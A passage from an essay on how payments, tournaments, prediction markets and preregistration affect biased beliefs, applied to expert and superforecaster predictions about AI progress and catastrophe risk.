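Participants only had to say which conclusion the data supported, whatever they thought of gun control. After the data had gone from the screen, a random group learned that a correct answer would earn them an extra 10 cents. The money could therefore affect how they used or reported what they had already taken in, but not how hard they studied the numbers. Khanna and Sood ran a similar test with data on the minimum wage. The table gives the bias in each group, measured as the percentage who answered correctly when the right answer suited their politics minus the percentage who did so when it didn't.

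| Respondents | Bias without payment | Bias with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of concealed carry | 12.0 points | 13.9 points |
| Opponents of concealed carry | 14.4 points | −3.9 points |
| Opponents of a higher minimum wage | 27.3 points | 16.3 points |
| Supporters of a higher minimum wage | −10.7 points | −6.8 points |

Payment eliminated the bias among opponents of concealed carry but did not change it among supporters, who seem to have misread the table sincerely. But payment's effect differed between the two groups by about 20 points, with a standard error of nearly 12, so the difference could be due to chance. The 11-point improvement among opponents of a higher minimum wage could also be due to chance. The contrast over guns did appear again in a later sample of about 1,000 people, all of whom saw the version they would dislike. Payment raised correct answers among opponents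 of concealed carry from 26 to 33 percent, while supporters stayed at about a third.

Chung, Govindan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, objected that Khanna and Sood's sample had no people with poor numeracy and only 17 percent conservatives, which made it difficult to say whom payment helps. Khanna and Sood dropped the numeracy requirement for their later sample, however, and supporters of concealed carry were just as unresponsive. Chung and colleagues also argued that a reward can test whether money changes what people learn only if it is announced before they see the data. In their own study, which gave 3,050 respondents data on mask mandates, they therefore announced a $1 reward before showing the table.

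Khanna and Sood also asked respondents how convincing and how well done the gun study was. Paying respondents to report the result accurately made these ratings more biased. People who had conceded that the data went against them could keep their opinion by deciding that the study was poor. Khanna and Sood describe bias as having a "whack-a-mole nature." But the ratings earned no reward, because no rating is correct. Some of the new skepticism may therefore have been as insincere as the answers that payment had corrected. In a debate about AI, a skeptic might similarly report a startling test result accurately and then dismiss the test.

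### Shocks, losses and the price of wheat

Partisans have a public side to defend. Other experiments give people a private reason to hope, and nobody to impress. Economists often model such wishful thinking as a bargain: a person distorts her belief because it feels better, and accepts that she will make worse decisions. Suppose a distortion of size *d* gives her comfort worth *c* × *d*. If a scoring rule like Brier's pays up to a bonus of *M*, the distortion costs her *Md*²/2 in expected winnings. Fooling herself also takes mental effort, which costs *λd*². The best distortion for her is then

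*d* = *c* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

so a larger bonus should reduce the bias. If self-deception takes no effort, doubling the bonus should halve it.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments that tested this prediction. In one, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers did not affect the shock, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. They were right 72.3 percent of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6 percent when it was threatening. The other three experiments ran online and replaced the shocks with monetary losses. In the table, wishful thinking is the difference in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns.

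| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brief pattern | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| One brief pattern | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 17 points |
| Eight patterns in sequence | 426 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4 points |
| Red and blue dots | 407 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8 points |

In the three experiments with striped patterns, the larger bonus made no significant difference to wishful thinking, even when it was 200 times the smaller one. Where the bonus rose from £0.10 to £8, the bias went from 16.6 points to 17.0. Participants offered the larger bonus took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they could not look at the pattern again once it had disappeared.

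In the dot task, by contrast, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and could count them if they wanted. The larger bonus improved accuracy by about 1.6 points. It did not significantly reduce wishful thinking in the group as a whole, but it did among the 38 percent who said they sometimes counted. It had no effect on the 53 percent who never counted. The few who always counted were right 88 percent of the time, which left little room for any bias.

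This is the main evidence that payment reduces wishful thinking when effort can settle the question, but it comes from a subgroup. People chose whether to count, so the counters may have differed from the others in other ways. The idea has firmer support from a result found in all four experiments. The experimenters varied how hard each pattern was to identify, and wishful thinking was greater for the harder ones. If clearer evidence leaves less room for bias, a reward that leads people to obtain it should help.

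An earlier experiment also found that a larger bonus for accuracy made no difference. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students price charts and asked them to predict the price of wheat at a later date. Half were "Farmers," who would earn more if the price was high, and half were "Bakers," who would earn more if it was low. Everyone also got a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers, and the difference was smaller for charts that left the students less uncertain. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions, which should have cut the bias to a fifth if people were making the trade-off described above and self-deception carried no penalty of its own. The bias did not fall. The data were inconsistent with a reduction that large, though a modest reduction would have been harder to detect.

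There is some doubt about whether Mayraz's bias was real. Engelmann and colleagues report that people in a later replication leaned toward pessimism instead. In their own fifth experiment, they described the same payoffs to 600 people either as losses or as missed gains. People who faced losses showed 14 points of wishful thinking, while those who faced gains showed about 5 points of pessimism. Some of that pessimism may have been insurance, since someone who bets on missing the gain still collects the accuracy bonus if she does miss it. Mayraz's students also stood to gain, so his finding that the bonus didn't matter may concern a bias that appears only sometimes.

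### Insincerity, effort and ambiguity

One explanation fits most of these results. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to stop saying things they don't believe and to work harder on questions they can answer with more effort. It does little to correct someone's sincere optimism about a question she can't investigate further.

Other experiments that Engelmann and colleagues review fit the same pattern. In one, payment reduced biased recall, as we would expect if people can correct their memories by searching them more thoroughly. Rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their own team, and no amount of effort could have revealed the score of a game that hadn't happened. Rewards also did not reduce debaters' tendency to convince themselves of the side they had to argue.

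Fear seems to matter less than ambiguity, though it probably helps to start the bias, given the difference between losses and gains. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, participants said they were more anxious, but their wishful thinking rose by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The football fans had little to fear, and paying them for accuracy still didn't reduce their bias.

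Insincerity is a weaker explanation for the results on gun control, where both camps saw the same tables and heard the same offer. One could say that supporters of concealed carry were sincere and opponents were not, but the only evidence is that payment changed the opponents' answers, so the argument is circular. Insincerity also doesn't explain why supporters of a higher minimum wage did better with data that contradicted them. It is a good explanation for the large effects in surveys about the economy, where an appeal worked as well as cash, but a poor way to predict who will respond to payment on a new subject.

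### From survey respondents to AI experts

Some questions about AI resemble counting dots. Someone forecasting a benchmark score can read the test problems, look up earlier results and estimate the trend. Barnett did much of this only after he was in danger of losing his bet, and it changed his mind. A reward for accuracy could plausibly improve what people believe here, as well as what they say. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is more like judging the pattern after it has vanished, because more work can improve the arguments but can't settle the question. The experiments suggest that sincere bias about such a question would survive even a large reward.

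Insincere answers should be easier to correct, but experts may need larger payments than survey respondents do to answer truthfully. An anonymous respondent gives up almost nothing by admitting that unemployment fell, so a dollar is enough. Suppose a public figure's audience rewards calm forecasts, and that lowering her stated probability of catastrophe from 100 percent to zero would be worth $100,000 to her career, with smaller reductions worth proportionally less. Even a proper scoring rule leaves her a reason to understate her belief. If a perfect Brier score earned $1,000, and worse scores earned proportionally less, she would do best to report zero whatever she believed. Limiting the understatement to one percentage point would require raising the prize for a perfect score to $5 million.

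Company shares create a different problem because they give an employee a reason to hope that the technology is safe. She has little to gain by lying about her forecast, which hardly affects the share price, but the experiments with losses suggest that this kind of hope can distort what she sincerely believes. Her fear of catastrophe also pushes her towards believing that the technology is safe. An advocate whose salary depends on the danger has conflicting fears, because news that the technology is safe would relieve his fear of catastrophe but might mean losing his job. None of these experiments can show which fear would affect his beliefs more.

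Expertise could help, because experts can get more out of extra effort, or hurt, because they are better equipped to find fault with evidence they dislike. Chung and colleagues recount that some researchers have found that the most numerate people are the most biased when they interpret unwelcome data, while others have found that scientifically literate people are more easily persuaded by data from the opposing party. The participants in the payment experiments were students and online survey respondents, few of whom had spent years defending an answer.

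People who speak publicly about AI get rewards from their audience alongside any reward for accuracy, and the two can conflict. One of the headline experiments, with 998 participants, created a small version of this conflict. It paid some people to identify headlines that their own party would like, then paid them again to say which headlines were true. Their score, true headlines accepted minus false ones, was 2.4, compared with 3.0 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.0 for people who got no bonus. The difference between 2.4 and 2.0 was not significant. Thinking about what their allies would like seems to have removed much of the benefit of paying for accuracy. A prize might therefore do more for forecasts that experts submit privately than for forecasts that their employers and followers will read.

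## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A bettor who picks her own opponents and questions can build a strong record without being a good forecaster. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers choose the questions, often hundreds of them, and participants give probabilities for events on the same list. In a prediction market, anyone can trade on a question at the current price. Both create records that outsiders can check and combine many people's opinions into one number.

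### Many questions instead of one

Forecasters whose predictions fail can usually say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually, two excuses mentioned in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Vague wording also protects them, since "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Stating a numerical probability and a deadline removes the vagueness, and a long series of such forecasts makes the excuses less believable, because bad luck is unlikely to explain failure on most of a hundred questions.

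US intelligence agencies paid for the largest early tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that in one of them, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Each year, the winning team's organizers grouped the top performers into elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) found that these forecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, whereas their scores should have slipped back toward the average if they had merely been lucky. Some of the skill can also be taught. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. But probably few of these forecasters had a salary or reputation that depended on the answers,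 so their success is weak evidence of how scoring affects people who do.

A good forecasting record is useful only if someone consults it. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, describes how American intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting but did not work the results into their reports. Analysts saw that a bad forecast could embarrass them while a good one might be forgotten, and officials wanted explanations rather than just a number. An AI executive invited to join a tournament could reason the same way as the analysts.

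Prizes can also undermine the honesty that a proper scoring rule encourages. If only the top few forecasters win anything, someone with ordinary views may do better by exaggerating them, because an honest forecast probably won't win and an extreme one could if it turns out to be right.

Organizers can improve on individual forecasts by averaging them. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10, 30 and 50 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.517. Their average forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and this holds for any group and either outcome. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree. Averaging cancels much of the error when some panelists' interests lead them to forecast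 too high and others' too low, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### Inside the persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June through October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger says the organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. All participants estimated the chance, by several dates, that each of several causes would lead to human extinction or to a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

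Participants made their first forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, they merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage. The organizers offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

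Hadshar, in an overview written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a historical rate to start from, at about 0.004 percent, so the experts were not alarmed about every risk.

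In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants suggested reasons why so few people had changed their minds. One blamed strong team identities, and another doubted that written comment threads could change minds. A third recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the original point had faded. These reasons are plausible, but poor discussion can't be the whole explanation, since 22 people in a 2023 follow-up spent far longer on each other's arguments and still reached little agreement.

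Other comments concern the tournament's participants. Among the experts, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Also, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat AI risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Someone whose friends think the danger is large has a social reason to keep a high estimate. The estimate may still be right, but four months of argument with strangers does little to offset that social incentive.

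The smallest estimates are also hard to interpret. A reader noticed that asking the public for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages in the institute's survey lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, though that was a guess.

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes expected forecasting tournaments to bring opponents closer. They reasoned, in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), that people who have to turn slogans into probabilities would think more critically about their beliefs and become more moderate. In their study of a two-year tournament on American domestic events, active participants had less polarized policy preferences than non-forecasters and thought of the other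 side as more moderate. The company Good Judgment displays this finding on the website where it sells forecasts.

People who stick with a forecasting tournament may be more moderate to begin with, and it is hard to rule this out by comparing them with people who didn't forecast. Even if forecasting did moderate their policy preferences, those preferences can't be checked against an outcome, so nobody can say whether the change brought them closer to the truth.

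### How the first answers turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's questions. Four were about AI progress, with three covering tests of language models and one covering the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
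| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How much credit the experts deserve depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, multiplying the four ratios shifts the odds in the experts' favor by a factor of about 65. But the same general advances in language models led to all four results, and if the results count as one surprise, the factor is between 2 and 4.

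The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the AI experts were partly lucky that their field advanced quickly, but two fields are too few to tell.

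Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

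### What a track record can settle

Short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so neither camp can use these scores to dismiss the other, and a government that listened only to the most accurate participants would still not know which camp to believe.

A reader of the 2023 announcement suggested a different test, pointing to a few forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere who rated AI risk higher than the typical superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they had probably noticed it because it supported their own view.

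More questions would reduce the noise in the scores, but they would not solve the deeper problem that the two groups disagreed much more about AI's effects than about what it would be able to do. Their forecasts of AI's abilities were fairly close, with the median expert expecting an advanced AI system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. But experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

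After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered this survey raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, but the gap widened from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Even perfect forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved, because it is about whether people will control and regulate the systems they build.

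Some of the questions due in 2030 could still help show whether the superforecasters or the experts are more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he does, and the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09 if he doesn't.

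### Paying people to predict each other

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. In the standard version, organizers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to search carefully for the truth, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth.

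Karger and colleagues illustrate how rewarding forecasters only for matching one another can go wrong. In their example, three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero with no work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. All three answers are stable because no one gains by giving a different answer from the others. The proposed remedy is to include someone known to work hard, whom the others can match only by working hard themselves.

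That argument assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. On AI extinction, hardworking people reached answers eight times apart. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate of a risk is *t*, she expects the other group to say *m*, and she gives weight *α* to being right and *π* to the prize. Under the quadratic rewards that Karger and colleagues use, her best report is

(*αt* + *πm*) / (*α* + *π*)

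If a forecaster believes the probability is 5 percent, expects the others to say 1 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 2 percent. If the others were more alarmed than she is, the same incentive would push her report up. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that forecasters' information is unbiased, but a remedy for distorted belief can't rely on that assumption.

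In a randomized test with 1,284 people, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of things like oil prices and the weather less than a month ahead. It did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates. Participants had to match a panel of superforecasters, who had proven themselves on short-range questions. No comparable panel exists for extinction, because nobody has a proven record of forecasting it.

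A second study shows that two groups can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams never spoke to each other, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking. But their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and 317,000 people had died by late September. Both teams had drawn on published models and news reports, and anyone who shared the common error would have scored well for it. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though typically something close to it.

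In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, against 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar explains why this pattern may not justify discounting the more worried forecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters earned higher scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent many hours discussing forecasts together. Karger and colleagues' later paper on the XPT does report that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried others were, but people can misjudge their colleagues' views without being wrong about AI.

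### A standing panel of experts

A tournament that ends after four months can't track how people's forecasts change with the evidence. Since June 2025 the institute has therefore put new questions each month to a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a remedy that ended every disagreement would still leave the experts quite unsure.

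The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 forecasts for AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology like electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups narrowed even though no one had organized a debate between them.

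The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the panel forecast the dangers a few weeks later. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Experts put the chance of a smaller disaster before the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, at 62 percent, and superforecasters put it at 70 percent. Questions about smaller disasters are useful for scoring because many people would survive to check the forecasts.

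Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene would therefore get no credit yet, despite being substantially right.

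Early results suggest that the panel, like the XPT, is underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than it looked.

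A second case is stronger evidence that the panel underestimated the speed of AI progress. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Still, both questions were about the speed of AI progress, and the results are not evidence about whether the panel's risk estimates are too low.

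The institute also misdescribed the panel's best-known result at first. Researchers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that the closest match among three descriptions may still be a poor match. They also pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 20 percent for the rapid scenario, because he expects a fifth of his colleagues to choose it. After these objections, the institute changed the wording.

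The later question about AGI avoids that confusion, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the panel still decides the answer to both questions. A panelist who has forecast slow progress for years will vote on whether progress was slow, and will have a reputation to protect.

### How prices combine beliefs

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 20 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 30 percent chance expects to make 10 cents and should buy, while someone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance should sell. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and traders then read the price as a probability.

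Suppose that each trader sizes her bets to make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The price then settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $900 and thinks the event has a 10 percent chance, and another has $100 and thinks it has a 60 percent chance, the price is 15 cents. If the event happens, they end with $600 and $400. If they then trade on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price is 30 cents. Markets thus give more weight to people who have been right, without anyone having to keep score, and to people who started out rich.

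The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money markets, gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. An announcement is easy to verify, but the company decides whether to make one, and it might announce AGI for publicity or avoid the word for legal reasons.

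Employees of AI companies have an advantage in prediction markets because they can trade on confidential information. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million and that AI companies were scrambling to stop staff from making such trades. Whether insider trading is a problem depends on the purpose of the market. If an engineer who knows the release date buys until the price reaches 95 cents, the forecast improves, and the public learns something that the company was hiding. But outsiders who keep losing to engineers will stop trading, and without them informed traders can make little profit. An employee with a large position may also want to hurry or delay a release that ought to depend on safety tests. And insiders know more about next month's product than about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2060.

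### Why catastrophe is hard to trade

Long horizons weaken the incentive to correct a price. A trader who is certain that an event won't happen in the next ten years can buy a contract that pays $1 if she is right. But if she could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth only 68 cents to her today. She won't pay more than that, so the market's implied probability of the event can stay as high as 32 percent without giving her a reason to bet against it. She would pay about 5 cents for a contract that ends in 2100. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits, but few people want to wait until 2100 for a modest profit.

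If few people trade in a prediction market, one determined person can set the price. A company that wanted investors or regulators to see a low probability of disaster might be able to push the price down cheaply by selling contracts. Other traders would profit by buying those contracts in a busy market, but they might not bother in a thinly traded one with a distant deadline. The price would then reflect the company's interest instead of anyone's belief. Play-money sites attract people to questions like these, but their traders lose little by being wrong.

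Payoffs are the most serious difficulty. If a dollar after a catastrophe is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar today, a trader who puts the probability of catastrophe at *p* will pay at most

*pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Someone who believes 30 percent, and thinks money would keep a tenth of its value, will pay 4 cents. If the event is extinction, *v* is zero and so is the price, however frightened the traders are. A prepaid bet like Caplan's avoids this problem, but on an exchange strangers would have to trust the pessimist to repay them.

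Traders can instead bet on earlier events that might signal danger, or on conditional questions such as whether a disaster will follow if governments restrict AI. Conditional prices are easy to misread. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments were most likely to impose when deaths were already high. A forecaster could therefore expect more deaths with a mandate than without one while believing that the mandate saves lives. Governments may likewise restrict AI only after something frightening has happened, so market prices could imply a higher risk of disaster with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions work.

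## Predictions registered in advance

Bets, tournaments and markets need other participants, but someone who wants others to hold her to her judgment can publish a dated prediction on her own before anyone knows the outcome. As in a tournament, stating a probability and a deadline leaves less room for vague wording. A forecaster who wrote nothing down may sincerely remember having expected whatever happened, and one who made thirty predictions across talks and posts can cite the eight that came true and leave out the rest.

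### From a sentence to a scorable prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, reviewed this one after the deadline in *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025). She marked it false "in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines, for example, was not a relevant measure. But the sentence she graded doesn't specify a measure, and it is unclear whose code Amodei meant. Someone who counted lines at a single company could have reached a different verdict.

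A registered version might look like this (the details are invented):

| Element | Registered version |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI write at least 90 percent of new code at large US software companies? |
| Probability | 60 percent |
| Date | 30 September 2025 |
| Resolution criteria | Count the lines that programmers at ten named companies add to their products that month. Yes if AI produced at least 90 percent of them and no human rewrote them. |
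| Grader | A named researcher with no stake in any AI company, whose ruling is final |
| Full list | All of the forecaster's predictions for 2025, on one public page |

The forecaster has to name the grader early because someone must decide whether a line with one edited word still counts, and by September everyone will know whom each answer helps. She also has to publish the full list, because readers can check her calibration only if they see the failed predictions too.

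A precise prediction is more likely to be wrong than a vague one, as Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, explained on the AXRP podcast in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Precise criteria can also fail to measure what the prediction was about, as they did in Caplan's bet with Steyn, and counting lines of code might have the same problem here.

### Registration in medicine, economics and psychology

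Scientists have long used a similar remedy called preregistration, in which researchers publicly file their hypotheses and main measures before they see the results. This matters because a heart trial may record many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Even if the drug does nothing, each measure has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With ten independent measures, the chance of at least one such result is about 22 percent, and researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can report the one that looks significant.

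Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so the investigators in almost half of them could have reported a success if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

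Registration and the date of publication coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, and nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have produced more positive results. They do not claim that registration caused the change.

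Registration may do little if researchers can file a vague entry. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses or reporting selectively until a result counts as significant. It leaves too many results just past the threshold for significance and too few just short of it. Of the 83 articles with preregistered trials, 44 had a detailed plan of analysis and 39 did not.

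Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking, which makes sense because the main economics registry requires few details and nobody there vets the plans. Trials with a detailed plan did show less p-hacking, at least around the usual 5 percent threshold. But researchers chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been more careful and less likely to p-hack anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. They call their own study exploratory because they posted its plan after collecting the test statistics. They also mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys that found no sign that registration rules at medical journals had changed the pattern of results near the threshold, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the heart trials.

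Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

The 96 percent is suspicious on its own. If a typical experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a common target, then only about 80 percent of the tests would have succeeded even if every hypothesis in those papers were true. One would expect 44 percent if about half of the hypotheses were true and 5 percent of the false ones passed by luck (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44).

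Still, the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. *Registered Reports*, an early case for the format, recommended it partly as a way to get replications published. If psychologists use the format to recheck findings they doubt, they will get more failures even if they are no less biased than their colleagues.

A drop in positive results also doesn't show that beliefs have become more accurate. If a journal rejected every positive finding, its readers would wrongly conclude that nothing works. To learn whether registration brings published results closer to the truth, we need an independent estimate of the truth. Brodeur and colleagues cite one attempt, by Kvarven and colleagues, who compared pooled published estimates for 15 psychology findings with estimates from large replications. The published effects were about three times as large on average. In psychology,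 then, a remedy that reduces positive findings probably brings readers' beliefs closer to the truth. No one has a comparable reason to think that more cautious AI forecasts would be more accurate.

### Grading *AI 2027*

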